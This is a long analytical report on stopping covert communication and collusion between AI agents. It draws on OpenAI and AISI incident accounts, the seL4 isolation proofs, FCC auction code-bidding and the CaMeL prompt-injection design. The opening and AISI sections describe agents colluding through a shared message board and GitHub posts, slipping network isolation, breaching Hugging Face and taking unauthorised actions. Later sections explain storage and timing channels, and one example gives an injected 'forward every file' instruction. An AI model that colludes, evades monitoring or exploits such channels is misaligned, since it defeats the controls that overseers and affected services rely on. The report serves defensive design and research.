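Having two network layers helps when one of them fails. If each failed independently 1% of the time, both would fail at once 1 time in 10,000. But this calculation only applies to connections the layers are supposed to block. Both layers allow traffic to an approved service, so adding another layer would not stop agents from communicating through that service.

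Isolating, restricting or replacing supporting services is therefore the measure that matters most for communication between agents, though it is also the least specific. One way to do this would be to give each run a read-only set of packages, fixed before the run begins, so that no agent could change what another sees. This would require more storage and preparation, and tasks would fail whenever an agent needed a package that nobody had included.

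OpenAI still allows some high-risk runs to use a service that holds cached copies of internet pages. If several runs share that cache, someone has to check, as with Artifactory, whether a request from one run can leave a trace that another can find. Blocking all routes to the internet would not rule this out, because two agents can communicate inside a network that has no internet access.

OpenAI intends to have its own models attack the barriers regularly to test whether they hold. This is a better test than checking the configuration once, since small changes to a network can reopen a route months later. To cover collusion, the tests would have to look for ways to pass a message between two runs as well as ways to escape.

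In late August, OpenAI reported that the changes had caused "significant cost and delays to frontier research". It had paused reinforcement learning, a form of training by reward, on the models it was preparing for release, and its largest planned training run was still on hold. These costs include work on alignment and monitoring, so they do not show how much isolation alone cost.

### The monitoring remedies

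OpenAI already monitored the reasoning of most of its internal coding agents. It now also requires this monitoring for all training and evaluation that involves tool use by models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack. For the most severe alerts, the staff on duty should pause the activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

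OpenAI estimates that its current system would have alerted the security team more than a day before agents breached Hugging Face. Such an alert could well have prevented the breach, but not necessarily much of the communication between agents. The board returned on the afternoon of 8 July, about 60 hours before the first confirmed leak of data from a Hugging Face server, so an alert just over a day before the breach could have come as much as 36 hours after the agents resumed contact.

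The estimate probably also overstates the system's performance. During its investigation, OpenAI used hindsight to make its monitors better at detecting the kinds of behaviour involved, so a test on the same incident is less informative about behaviour that nobody has seen before. The agents were also easy to detect because they reasoned openly about the board, and Taylor and colleagues' findings give reason to doubt that later models will always do so.

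An alert is also useful only if somebody acts on it. On 27 June responders had already identified the message board, but the evaluation continued. Had the new 30-minute rule applied to that alert, staff would have had to stop the run because the alarm was real.

### Limits of the two reports

OpenAI was investigating its own failure, and its account is the only source for much of the history before 7 July, including the first notes and the rebuild. Wijk and colleagues saw only one transcript from before the rebuild, and OpenAI had excluded the training incidents from the scope of their work. They did not see OpenAI's report before publication, so their report does not confirm it.

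Their figures for July are more independent, though not completely. They spent six days on OpenAI's premises, used data that OpenAI selected and provided, and gave OpenAI the right to remove non-public information. They took no payment apart from free use of OpenAI's models, and they say OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions except where they note it. They also acknowledge that wanting to keep companies willing to invite outside investigators affected some of their judgement calls in drafting and editing.

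The main data were a copy of the message board and about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of words or word fragments long. These data are estimated to cover a little over 90% of agents' activity on the main board between 7 and 13 July. Agents that used only other channels could be missing, so the figure of 1,200 agents applies only to the main board.

No team could read that much text in six days, so Wijk and colleagues relied heavily on agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, which made errors that the investigators sometimes noticed only much later. About 5% of the agents in the attack ran on the same model, and the investigators say they cannot rule out that the model misled them. The message counts are fairly reliable because they come largely from the stored entries, but the classifications of what agents wanted or why they joined are less reliable.

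### Separate runs and a public code repository

A similar channel appeared later in July 2026 at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI). AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) covers 122 runs of cybersecurity challenges by seven models, each in a virtual machine. One agent left public messages on GitHub, a website where programmers share code, offering to collaborate with other agents on the same challenge. It also left instructions for reusing accounts and other material it had created, and later agents found and used them.

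AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access and reports that none tried to break out of the virtual machines, so no barrier had failed. Willison (2026), a software developer, was surprised that AISI had not restricted the network at all. The virtual machines protected AISI's own systems from the agents, but any two runs that could read and write on the same public website had a storage channel between them.

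Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 unauthorised actions in these tests, so improvised contact between runs is probably not specific to OpenAI's training methods.

OpenAI could remove Artifactory from its network, but AISI has no control over GitHub and can only restrict what its agents do there. AISI will now require a specific justification for internet access. Letting agents download from public sites but not post to them would have closed the channel they used. A small channel could still remain, because some sites publish download counts.

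## What a proof of isolation covers: the seL4 kernel

OpenAI's isolation failed at a service that nobody had checked as a possible route between agents. Since the 1970s, operating-system researchers have tried to replace such checks with mathematical proof that one program cannot affect what another observes. Their most complete result is for seL4, a small kernel, which is the part of an operating system that controls the hardware and keeps programs apart.

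### The confinement problem

In 1973 Lampson asked how to run a program so that it cannot leak the information it works with, and named this the confinement problem. Suppose a customer gives private data to a service program that somebody else owns. The program needs the data to do its job, so denying it access doesn't solve the problem. The customer will usually never know if the program secretly passes the data to its owner, whereas a miscalculation leaves a wrong answer as evidence.

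A program can even leak data to its owner by encoding it in the amount of the bill, since the owner gets a copy. Lampson proposed letting the customer calculate the bill from published prices, while the service could still refuse the job.

The simplest rule for confinement is total isolation, which forbids the program from calling any other. Lampson considered this impractical because it rules out even ordinary requests to the operating system. A looser rule lets a confined program call another that is also confined or that the customer trusts. Under either rule, the program must keep nothing from one job to the next, so an agent with a notebook would not qualify. The operating system cannot be confined because it has to serve everyone, so the customer has to trust it and needs a precise statement of what it is trusted to do.

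### Noninterference

*Security Policies and Security Models* (Goguen and Meseguer, 1982) describes a computer as a machine that moves from state to state as its users act and shows each user certain outputs. Under its definition, party A does not interfere with party B if deleting all of A's actions would change nothing that B observes.

Let *w* be any sequence of actions by all the parties, and let purge_A(*w*) be the same sequence without A's actions. If obs_B(*w*) stands for everything B observes during *w*, then A does not interfere with B when

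obs_B(*w*) = obs_B(purge_A(*w*)) for every possible *w*.

Suppose processes A and B share a disk with ten free blocks, and neither can read the other's files. If A takes all ten blocks, the system refuses B's request for one. That request would have succeeded if A had left the blocks free, so A interferes with B and can send it a bit by taking the blocks or leaving them. If the designer instead reserves five blocks for each process, B gets the same answer whatever A does, but A can never use more than five blocks, even when B needs none.

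A tester who tried the shared disk only with A taking four blocks would have found no difference. One failed comparison shows interference, but ruling it out requires a proof rather than any number of successful comparisons, because the definition covers every possible sequence.

The definition is useful for analyzing collusion because it doesn't depend on intentions or the meaning of messages. By this definition, OpenAI's runs were already interfering with each other when they downloaded packages, before any agent left a note.

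Most systems need to allow some influence. In the code review example, the author must send its changes to the reviewer. A designer can write the permitted flows as arrows between parties and forbid the rest. Intransitive noninterference, a later version of the definition, can allow information to flow from A to B through a filter while forbidding A to send anything to B directly.

### From separate machines to a separation kernel

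The surest way to keep two programs apart is to give each its own computer and connect the computers only where necessary. Rushby's *Design and Verification of Secure Systems* (1981) proposed a kernel that provides the same isolation on one machine. This separation kernel divides the machine's memory and processor time into partitions and links them only where the designer has allowed it. Ideally, a program in one partition could not detect whether it had the computer to itself.

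The approach reduces the amount of code that has to be trusted. If the kernel keeps the partitions apart, the programs inside them can be large and unreliable without breaking the isolation. A mainstream operating system is too large for anyone to prove much about all of its code, but a separation kernel can be small enough.

### The theorem about seL4

*seL4* (2013), by Murray, Matichuk and colleagues, presents the first complete machine-checked proof of information-flow security for the code of a general-purpose kernel. The proof covers the 8,830 lines of C that implement seL4. It assumes that every program running after startup is malicious, knows the whole system's code, and works with the others to get around the security policy. This is the right assumption for studying collusion, and it is stronger than what most tests of AI agents assume.

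Their definition, nonleakage, compares two runs of the same system. Let the runs start in states *s* and *t*, and let *s*ₙ and *t*ₙ be the states after *n* steps. For a partition *p*, let *S* contain *p*, the scheduler, and every partition that the policy allows to influence *p* within those steps, directly or through others. The theorem is then, slightly simplified:

if *s* and *t* agree on everything in *S*, then *s*ₙ and *t*ₙ agree on *p*.

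If the policy allows no communication between A and B, *S* for partition B contains only B and the scheduler. B will therefore end up with the same contents in both runs, even if A holds different secrets or does different things with them.

Unlike Goguen and Meseguer's definition, nonleakage does not hide that A took a step. Murray and colleagues chose it because seL4 runs the partitions on a fixed schedule that need not be secret from any partition, so revealing that A ran gives away no new information.

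The proof covers execution one step at a time. If the running partition has no permission to influence *p*, an earlier proof shows that its step changes nothing in *p*. If it has permission, the result in *p* must depend only on information that *p* may receive. One-way notifications were among the hardest cases, because the sender must get the same result whether or not anyone is waiting for the message. Otherwise the receiver could signal back over a one-way link by choosing whether to wait.

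Most of this work concerned a specification of the kernel that is simpler than its C code. An earlier proof, which took about 25 person-years, had shown that the code does only what the specification permits. Such a proof is not normally enough for security. *Mathematical Models of Computer Security* notes that security properties tend to be lost when developers turn a specification into a program step by step. For example, a specification might let the kernel return either of two free addresses. Code that picks between them according to another partition's secret would obey the specification but leak the secret.

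Murray and colleagues therefore removed from the specification every open choice whose result a program could detect. This took about 23 of the project's 51 person-months, nearly as much effort as the security proof.

### The configuration and the assumptions

The theorem applies only to a restricted setup of seL4. Each restriction removes something the kernel could not otherwise keep separate, but also has a drawback.

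| Restriction | What it prevents | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Partitions run in a fixed order for fixed times | One partition's workload determining when another runs | Unused time goes to waste |
| The kernel's timer is the only device that can interrupt a program | Signals through interrupts, which seL4 does not isolate by partition | Programs must keep checking whether a device needs attention |
| Links between partitions are permanent | A signal in both directions when one side removes a link | The system cannot drop a connection while it runs |
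| Devices have no direct access to memory | Devices reading or writing memory outside the kernel's control | The processor has to move the data itself |

The proof led to the rule about permanent links. In seL4 a program needs a capability, a token it cannot forge, to use an object such as a mailbox. The kernel deletes the object when the last capability for it disappears, so a partition that deleted its own capability could find out whether another partition still held one. Murray and colleagues closed this channel by keeping a spare copy of each such capability where no partition can reach it. They write that some of the channels they found surprised even people who had worked with seL4 for years.

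The seL4 proof partly answers Lampson's doubt that anyone could find every channel in a system. The shared resource matrix from Section 1 depends on analysts to list the right operations and variables. With the proof, if the model contains a channel that people missed, a step fails and shows where to look. But the people who write the model still have to include everything that matters.

The proof assumes that the hardware behaves as the model describes, that 450 lines of assembly code are correct, and that the kernel starts up correctly. It originally relied on the compiler as well. Trustworthy Systems' *The seL4 verification project* lists further proofs that the compiled program matches the C code on ARMv7 and 64-bit RISC-V processors.

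Murray and colleagues warned that someone could adapt seL4 to a new processor and forget to clear an extra register, a small store inside the processor, when switching between partitions. The theorem might still hold for the model while programs used the register to communicate. The release notes for version 16.0.0 from seL4 (2026) describe a related flaw, in which the kernel did not switch a register properly on some Arm processors, including in verified configurations. With the right timing, one thread could overwrite a value that another was about to read. The developers rated this a medium-severity data integrity problem, but it also meets the definition of a storage channel. The proof assumed correct switching, so the flaw did not reveal an error in it.

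### Why the proof leaves out timing

The model includes the kernel's timer ticks but not how long each instruction takes. It treats two runs as the same if they leave B with the same data, even if B waited longer in one. The theorem therefore covers storage channels through memory, processor registers and the kernel's own data, but gives little assurance about timing channels.

Real programs can measure those delays. A processor keeps recently used data in a cache, which is much faster than main memory. B fills part of the cache with its own data and waits. During its turn, A either replaces that data or leaves it alone. B then times how long it takes to read the data again. A slow read means 1 and a fast read means 0, although neither A nor B has changed anything in the other's memory.

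Trustworthy Systems, the research group behind seL4, acknowledges that the hardware model does not capture every channel and adds that information-flow proofs "can never be absolute".

### A 100-bit-per-second channel

Suppose process A can either use a 10-millisecond slot or give it up, and process B can see which. The choice carries at most one bit, and there are 100 slots in a second:

1 bit ÷ 0.010 seconds = 100 bits per second.

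If A and B take turns on one processor, the rate is lower. A bit takes 20 milliseconds when A uses its slot and 10 when it doesn't. If both are equally common, the average is 15 milliseconds, which gives about 67 bits per second. The rate could be above 100 bits per second if B can tell at what point in a slot A stops. With 16 distinguishable stopping times, each slot would carry log₂(16) = 4 bits.

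The US Department of Defense's *Trusted Computer System Evaluation Criteria* (1985) classed a covert channel's bandwidth as high if it exceeded 100 bits per second, roughly the speed of many older computer terminals. It considered channels below 1 bit per second acceptable in most settings, and recommended that systems be able to record the use of any channel that might exceed 1 bit in ten seconds. The channel in the example is at the edge of "high" and would have to be at least 100 times slower to count as acceptable.

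These thresholds suit an organisation worried about leaking large amounts of text, but a 128-bit encryption key can leak in just over a second at 100 bits per second and in about two minutes at 1 bit per second.

The system can close the channel completely by giving A its slot whether or not A has any work. Suppose A and B alternate and A has work for only a fifth of its slots. B could use 90% of the processor's time under a flexible schedule, but under this one it gets 50%, and the processor is idle for 40%. A designer who can accept a small leak might let A hand over its time only once every two seconds. This limits the channel to half a bit per second, though B has to wait longer for the spare time.

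According to lecture notes from Purdue University, Lipner concluded in 1975 that systems could close storage channels with little loss of efficiency, but that closing timing channels seemed to reduce performance unreasonably. Later work on seL4 shows that much of that performance loss is avoidable.

### Time protection and its measured cost

Fixed slots do not stop A from leaving traces in the cache. *Time Protection* describes additions to seL4 meant to make each partition's speed independent of what the others do. The kernel clears the processor's small caches at every switch between partitions and gives each partition its own section of the larger ones. Each partition also gets its own copy of the kernel, because two programs that call the same kernel code can signal to each other through the parts of the cache that code occupies.

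Clearing a cache creates another channel, because clearing takes longer when A has changed more data. The kernel therefore waits until a fixed time has passed before starting B, even if it finishes clearing early.

The researchers built these channels and measured them with and without protection. On an Intel processor, the channel through shared kernel code carried 0.79 bits every 2 milliseconds, or 395 bits per second, almost four times the 1985 threshold for "high". With protection, it fell below 0.001 bits per transmission, the limit of what their tool could reliably detect. Protection also closed a channel through timer interrupts that had carried 0.9 bits per time slice.

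One channel stayed open on the Intel processor, through the second-level cache. It carried 2.7 bits per transmission without protection and about 0.05 with it. At 100 transmissions a second, that would be 5 bits per second, more than was considered acceptable in 1985. The researchers traced the leak to hardware that predicts which data a program will need next, and they had no targeted way to reset it. Clearing all the caches closed the channel but took about 3% of a 10-millisecond time slice, compared with about 0.3% for the selective method.

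In a set of standard programs, full time protection slowed execution by an average of 3.4% on the Intel processor and 1.1% on an Arm processor. The worst cases were about 11% and 7%. These figures exclude the idle time from fixed slots, and the processors were already old in 2019. Hardware designed for the purpose can make switching faster. *Systematic Prevention of On-Core Timing Channels by Full Temporal Partitioning* (2022) reports that each switch takes an extra 3,000 to 21,000 processor cycles, depending on the type of cache. At one billion cycles per second, that is at most 0.2% of a 10-millisecond slice.

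The larger drawback is that partitions cannot run at the same time on different cores, the separate processing units of a modern chip. The cores share connections to memory, so A can use up bandwidth and B can notice the slowdown. The researchers knew of no mainstream hardware that could divide this bandwidth strictly enough. To exclude covert channels, they had to assume that only one partition runs at any moment, however many cores the chip has.

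### The proofs in 2025 and 2026

*seL4 security proofs now complete on AArch64*, an announcement from mid-2026, reports that the company Proofcraft has extended the proof of confidentiality to 64-bit Arm processors. The proof still does not cover timing.

The flaws found recently fall outside the proofs' guarantees. seL4 (2025) disclosed a bug in versions before 14.0.0 that could crash the kernel, but only in unverified configurations for Intel-type processors. Of the three security flaws fixed in version 16.0.0, one affected only unverified configurations and the other two concerned the proofs' assumptions. According to the seL4 Foundation's *seL4 News*, the developers then audited code that the proofs do not cover and released version 17.0.0 with further fixes. Anthropic had reported several of the problems.

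The proof of time protection is unfinished. The original plan, according to *Where are we with Time Protection?* (Sison, 2026), was to record every memory address the kernel touches. This changed so much of the model that the existing proofs still had more than 685 breakages after some repairs. The team now wants to prove that the kernel never holds a reference to an address outside a fixed permitted set. In September 2026 the team was still working on this proof for the specification, with the C code to follow.

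Sison also showed that a one-way link through shared memory, where one partition writes to a page and another may only read it, can leak information backwards. Reading the page changes what is in the cache, so the writer can learn what the reader did by timing its own access. The 2013 theorem allows such links because they have no storage channel in the reverse direction. Copying the data into separate memory at each switch closes the timing channel but adds about 19% to 34% overhead per page.

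### What carries over to AI agents

A company could run the author's and the reviewer's tools in separate seL4 partitions, which would give it much stronger grounds than a configuration check for believing that the agents cannot signal through the kernel's memory or data. The models themselves are harder to include because large models usually run on specialised chips that rely on direct access to memory, which the proof excludes. seL4's *Verified Configurations* confirms that none of the current proofs cover the hardware that would limit such access.

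The models would therefore probably run on another machine. If both agents used the same model server, one could signal the other by sending many requests, which would slow the other's replies. Murray and colleagues assume that whoever sets up the system prevents partitions from communicating through external devices, so the theorem does not cover a model server, a test server or a public website. Similarly, *Time Protection* calls covert channels between cloud customers' virtual machines impossible to prevent, because the machines can communicate with the outside world, and aims only to stop accidental leaks.

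In a keynote abstract for the seL4 Summit (2026), Rajan made the general point that a whole system can remain unpredictable even when every component behaves exactly as proved. In principle, designers could extend the model to include the services. That would be difficult for a large commercial product whose code changes every few weeks, but much easier for a read-only set of packages.

Noninterference is still useful as a test when a proof isn't feasible. An engineer can run the reviewer's environment twice with the same inputs, have the author behave differently each time, and compare everything that reaches the reviewer, including when it arrives. Any unexplained difference is a possible channel. The reviewer doesn't need to act the same way in both runs, and a language model often won't.

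Noninterference does not rule out the matching choices that two copies of one model can make without communicating. It also puts no limit on what an agent sends over a permitted link. The CaMeL design narrows such links by passing only typed values between models. seL4 would deliver whatever the author sent the reviewer, including a signal in the wording of a comment.

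## Restricting what a message can say: the US spectrum auctions

If two parties need a link, a designer can still limit what messages on it may contain. The US Federal Communications Commission (FCC) did this in its auctions of mobile-phone licences, after some companies had used the amounts of their bids to send messages. It first restricted the amounts and later hid the bidders' names until the auction ended. The FCC also publishes the bids, so economists can look for signs of collusion before and after each change.

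### Bids that every rival could see

The FCC has auctioned spectrum licences since 1994. Each licence lets its holder use one band of radio frequencies in one area. In the FCC's simultaneous ascending auction, many licences go on sale at once and bidding proceeds in rounds. A company can bid on any licences that its deposit entitles it to, and each new bid must beat the current highest by a minimum, typically 5% to 15% in the 1990s. Bidding stays open on every licence until a round passes without a new bid on any of them. The highest bidder on each licence then pays what it bid.

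In the 1990s the FCC published every bid and the bidder's name after each round. The Department of Justice's *Competitive Impact Statement* (1998) explains that this was useful because bidders were unsure what the new technology would cost or earn, and could refine their estimates by watching what others were willing to pay.

FCC rules barred bidders from discussing their bids with each other once they had applied to take part, but bidders could still communicate through their bids. An ordinary bid was an ambiguous message, however, since rivals could not easily tell why a company had made it. The company might want the licence, think the price looked low, want to keep its right to bid later, or be warning a rival away from another licence.

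### Market numbers in the last three digits

Some bidders removed this ambiguity in the auction of the D, E and F frequency blocks, which ran from August 1996 to January 1997. The FCC had divided the country into 493 numbered markets, with three licences in each. Bids were in whole dollars and often ran to millions, so a bidder could put a market number in the last three digits by changing the bid by less than $1,000. Cramton and Schwartz (1999), in *Collusive Bidding in the FCC Spectrum Auctions*, call this code bidding.

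Their main example is a dispute between two companies, US West and McLeod, over a licence in Rochester, Minnesota, which was market 378.

| Round | Rochester | Waterloo, Iowa | Marshalltown, Iowa |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 | | McLeod: $287,000 | McLeod: $56,000 |
| 58 | McLeod: $795,000 | | |
| 59 | US West: $875,000 | US West: $313,378 | |
| 60 | | McLeod: $345,000 | |
| 62 | McLeod: $963,000 | | |
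| 64 | US West: $1,059,000 | | US West: $62,378 |
| 65 | | | McLeod: $69,000 |

US West had shown no earlier interest in the two Iowa licences, and McLeod could tell from the ending 378 why US West was bidding on them now. To get them back, McLeod had to raise its bids by $58,000 and $13,000. It then stopped bidding on Rochester, which US West won. Klemperer (2002) points out in *What Really Matters in Auction Design* that the punishment cost US West nothing, because McLeod outbid it in Iowa.

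A code could also carry a threat or an offer. In round 117 a company called Mercury placed a bid on Lubbock, Texas, that ended in 013, the number for Amarillo, where its rival High Plains held the highest bid. High Plains kept bidding on Lubbock. In round 121 Mercury placed a bid on Amarillo that ended in 264, the number for Lubbock. According to the Department of Justice, Mercury was offering to stop bidding on Amarillo if High Plains gave up Lubbock. High Plains gave up Lubbock in round 128, although it would have paid more for the licence, and Mercury stopped bidding on Amarillo.

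High Plains also complained to the FCC. The FCC's *Memorandum Opinion and Order* (1997) records Mercury's defence that such endings were a "common practice", and reports evidence of them in nine of the 32 markets where Mercury had won licences. The FCC later proposed to fine Mercury $650,000. In 1998 the government sued Mercury and two other bidders, and the head of its antitrust division said their invitations to collude were "as clear and unmistakable as those traditionally made in person or by phone", according to the Department of Justice's *Justice Department Sues Three Firms Over FCC Auction Practices* (1998). The companies settled by promising not to use such codes again.

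### How many bidders signalled, and what they paid

Cramton and Schwartz, who had advised the Department of Justice on the matter, searched all 23,157 bids in the auction. Their program flagged a bid as possible retaliation if the bidder had shown no interest in that market for ten rounds, had lost the lead on another licence to the rival it was now outbidding within the past two rounds, and was still trying to win that other licence. The program found 559 candidates from round 40 onwards. The economists checked these by hand and discarded any with another plausible explanation. They also searched the whole auction for bids ending in market numbers.

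This left 37 bouts of signalling, some of which lasted several rounds. Bidders used codes in 23 of them and got the licence they wanted in 12 of those. In the other 14 they retaliated without a code, and succeeded in 7. The numbers are small, but they are no evidence that the digits made a threat more effective. If anything, they understate how well uncoded threats worked, because Cramton and Schwartz excluded some cases in which the rival gave way at once.

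Six of the 153 registered bidders signalled regularly, and they won 476 licences, with about 40% of the spectrum by population. On the D and E blocks they paid an average of $2.52 per inhabitant, compared with $4.34 for the other bidders. Adjusting for differences between markets, and for one company that paid unusually high prices, narrows the gap to about 31% ($3.06 against $4.41). On the F block, which was reserved for smaller companies and attracted more competition, average prices were almost equal, but adjusting them gives a less certain gap of about 16%. The study's published version evidently found larger gaps, since the Department of Justice cites it as finding that signallers paid 55% of what others paid on the D and E blocks and 75% on the F block.

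Signalling may not explain the whole difference. AT&T won nearly half of the six companies' licences, and other bidders tended to avoid competing with it even when an equivalent licence cost 50% more. They may have feared retaliation, or simply AT&T's wealth.

A more direct estimate gives a much smaller loss. Prices on the licences that bidders won just after successful signalling were $12 million to $18 million below what a statistical model predicted, in an auction that raised over $2 billion. Cramton and Schwartz think this misses most of the effect, because retaliation is visible only when an understanding breaks down, and a rival that stays away for fear of punishment makes no bids to count.

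### From free amounts to hidden names

The FCC's first remedy was click-box bidding, in which bidders choose from a list of amounts instead of typing their own. Bajari and Yeo (2008), in *Auction Design and Tacit Collusion in FCC Spectrum Auctions*, date it to the FCC's sixteenth auction. The list usually had nine amounts, from the minimum bid up to 80% or 90% above the current price. Bidders could therefore no longer signal through the last digits of their bids. The list also prevented typing errors, which had led several bidders to offer ten times what they intended.

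Bidders could still choose which licence to bid on, and some had already learned to signal that way. AT&T used a code once, early in the 1996–97 auction, and afterwards retaliated without one. In a 2006 auction, T-Mobile had led in Hawaii for about 60 rounds when a smaller company, Cavalier, outbid it. In response, T-Mobile retook Hawaii and made its only bid on Columbia, Missouri, where Cavalier had long led. Cavalier took Columbia back in the next round and never bid on Hawaii again.

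Before that auction, the Department of Justice had urged the FCC to hide bidders' names. It argued that trailing digits were "superfluous" when a bidder could send the same message by bidding in an unexpected market, and that rivals who could not identify each other would struggle to reach an understanding or punish a breach. The FCC decided to hide the names only if competition looked weak, meaning that the bidders' deposits entitled them to bid for less than three times the spectrum on sale. The ratio was 3.04, so the names stayed public.

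The FCC hid bidders' identities in its 2008 auction of frequencies around 700 MHz. During the auction it published only the highest bid on each licence, and for most licences it also gave bidders only one amount they could bid in each round. A company that was outbid could no longer see who had outbid it or which other licences that rival was leading on, so it did not know where to retaliate. It could still choose where and when to bid, and might guess a rival's identity from the rival's known business plans.

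Bajari and Yeo compared four auctions under the different rules. They counted bouts of retaliation only in the last two, and the table gives the result under their strictest definition.

| Auction | Permitted amounts | Names | Bids above the minimum | Bouts of retaliation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C block, 1995–96 | Any | Public | 48.7% | Not counted |
| Auction 35, 2000–01 | Nine | Public | 1.1% | Not counted |
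| AWS-1, 2006 | Nine | Public | 1.5% | 38 |
| 700 MHz, 2008 | One for most licences | Hidden | 0.03% | 17 |

Retaliation fell by more than half, although bidders placed over twice as many bids in 2008 as in 2006. Bajari and Yeo conclude that the new rules probably made collusion harder, but they warn that the licences, the companies and the industry also changed between auctions. Because the bidders' names were hidden, some of the 17 remaining bouts may be coincidences that look like retaliation. If so, the same method probably also counted some coincidences in 2006.

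### The capacity of a bid

The rule from Section 1, that a choice among *M* alternatives carries at most log₂(*M*) bits, shows how much each restriction removed.

| What the bidder chooses | Alternatives | Most it can carry |
|---|---|---|
| The last three digits | 1,000 | 10.0 bits |
| One of nine amounts | 9 | 3.2 bits |
| The only permitted amount | 1 | 0 bits |
| Which of 1,479 licences to bid on | 1,479 | 10.5 bits |

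Naming one of 493 markets takes log₂(493) ≈ 8.9 bits, which fits in three digits. With only nine amounts to choose from, a bidder would need three bids, since two allow 9 × 9 = 81 combinations and three allow 729. The bidders would also need a code for turning amounts into markets, whereas everyone in the 1996–97 auction already knew the market numbers. Signaling would also cost far more, because a bidder that chose the highest amount on the list to send a message might have to pay it.

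By this measure, the choice of licence has slightly more capacity than the digits the FCC removed. In practice it is a much noisier channel, because bidders constantly choose licences for ordinary reasons.

Even a channel with little capacity can be enough for collusion when the receiver has few possible plans to consider. Klemperer describes a German auction of ten blocks of spectrum in 1999. Mannesmann opened with 18.18 million marks per megahertz on blocks 1 to 5 and 20 million on blocks 6 to 10. New bids had to be at least 10% higher, and 18.18 million plus 10% is almost exactly 20 million. T-Mobil, the only serious rival, took this as an offer to split the blocks evenly at 20 million. It bid that amount on the first five and did not bid on the others, and the auction ended after two rounds.

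Mannesmann needed only two bid amounts to make its offer, one 10% above the other. It could have made the same offer by choosing bids from an FCC list, where the second amount was typically 1.1 times the first. If the two companies had agreed on the split beforehand, a single bit would have been enough to confirm it.

### Fixed fields for the reviewer

In the code review example, the company could replace the reviewer's written comments with a form. Suppose the form has a verdict (approve or reject), one of eight types of problem, a severity from one to five, and the number of the affected file, from 1 to 20. Its capacity is

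log₂(2 × 8 × 5 × 20) = log₂(1,600) ≈ 10.6 bits.

This is about 1% of the 951 bits in a free-text comment of 200 characters, but slightly more than the three digits that carried a market number. Removing the file number, which accounts for 4.3 bits, leaves 6.3 bits, but the author then has to find the faulty file. A less disruptive improvement is to leave the other fields blank whenever the reviewer approves a change, so that an approval cannot carry anything extra.

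The form makes it much harder for the agents to work out a plan. Spelling out a 100-character proposal letter by letter takes about 475 bits, or 45 reports, and the author would have to know how to decode them. But agents that already share a plan need only the verdict to carry it out, as noted in Section 1.

The reviewer can also signal by choosing which change to review next, as a bidder could by choosing a licence. With 30 changes waiting, that choice can carry another 4.9 bits. The company can prevent this by fixing the review order. If the company has many authors, it can also hide their names from the reviewer, although a recognisable coding style might reveal who they are.

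The FCC withheld the names from bidders only until the auction ended, and it kept a full record itself. A company can similarly have the reviewer write a detailed explanation to a log that people can read but the author cannot.

### What bidders and the seller lost

Bidders lost little from click-box bidding, since they could still see every price and every name. Several companies objected much more strongly to hiding the names. A bidder learns more from a price when it knows who offered it, because a less informed company can follow a better informed one. T-Mobile and others also wanted to know which technology their neighbours would use, since this affects interference and whether one company's customers can use another's network. According to Bajari and Yeo, MetroPCS and other bidders argued that hiding names would hurt small companies most, because small companies relied on the identity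 of rival bidders to reassure their lenders about a licence's value.

The Department of Justice replied that the company leading during an auction might not win, and might not yet have chosen its technology. By 2006 bidders could also learn what spectrum was worth from past auctions and resales, which bidders in the early auctions could not do. The department added that hiding the names might help small companies, because larger rivals could not single them out. Both sides were predicting, because the FCC had not yet held an auction with hidden names.

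The results of the 2008 auction don't settle the question. It raised $19 billion, and the price per unit of spectrum was more than twice that of 2006. But the 700 MHz frequencies sold in 2008 travel farther and pass through walls better, so they would probably have brought higher prices under either rule.

A sealed-bid auction, in which each company submits a single secret offer, hides much more. Idowu and colleagues note that a cartel member can break the agreement without the others noticing at once. However, bidders learn nothing from each other about what the item is worth. When Brazil sold a state bank this way, the Spanish bank BSCH bid more than three times as much as the runner-up and paid about $2.5 billion more than it needed to win. The seller gained, but fear of such a mistake can make companies oppose the format. Klemperer considers a compromise, an ascending auction with a final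 sealed round, which lets bidders learn something about the item's value from earlier bids but hides the last bids from rivals.

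## Passing only typed values between models: CaMeL

A form with fixed fields suits a reviewer, because the company knows in advance what a review must contain. An assistant that handles email, files and payments gets a different request every time. *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti et al., 2025) presents CaMeL, a Google DeepMind design that handles this variety by having a language model write a short program for each request. The program determines which values pass between models and gives each a type, such as an email address or a yes-or-no answer.

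CaMeL is designed to stop prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a web page, email or file, and an agent that reads the text follows them. Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, argues that the problem arises because language models receive the user's request and the contents of an email as one stream of text. No known method reliably makes a model follow the request while treating the email only as information.

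### From meeting notes to an email

In the CaMeL paper's main example, a user asks an assistant to send Bob a document that he requested at a meeting. The user adds that the meeting notes contain Bob's email address and the name of the document. A planning model reads this request, but not the notes, and writes a program along these lines:

```
notes    = find_notes("last meeting")
address  = ask_reader("What is Bob's address?", notes, type=EmailAddress)
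name     = ask_reader("Which document did Bob want?", notes, type=Text)
document = fetch_file(name)
send_email(recipient=address, attachment=document)
```

An interpreter, which is ordinary software and not a model, runs the program line by line. It fetches the notes and stores them in a variable whose contents the planning model never sees. It then gives the notes to a second, quarantined model, which has no tools and can only return a value of the declared type. If an attacker has added an instruction to the notes to forward every file in the folder, the quarantined model may try to follow it, but it cannot send anything or add a line to the program.

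The attacker would do better to give their own address as Bob's. It is a valid email address, so it passes the type check, and the unchanged program sends the document to the attacker. In 2023, Willison proposed the split between a planning model and a quarantined model, and Debenedetti and colleagues later pointed out this flaw in that design.

To deal with the false address, CaMeL's interpreter tags each value with its source and with the people who may read it. A value derived from others inherits their tags. Before each tool call, the interpreter checks the tags against a policy. The address came from notes that somebody else could have edited, so the interpreter sends the email only if the policy already accepts that recipient. Otherwise it can ask the user. As Willison notes, people who are asked often may start to approve requests without reading them, and somebody has to write and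 maintain the policies.

### What the design does about collusion

Debenedetti and colleagues did not design CaMeL to prevent collusion. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) says that designs of this kind trust the user, the planning model and the tools, and assume that the attacker controls only the data. If the planning model were colluding, it could write its accomplice's plan into the program, and the interpreter would carry it out wherever the policy allowed.

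The design still removes most of the conversation between the two models. They exchange typed values instead of free text, through a program that neither can rewrite during the run. The planning model can put any text into its questions, but it has to write them without seeing the data. It gets no reply while the program runs, so the quarantined model cannot negotiate with it or suggest a different plan.

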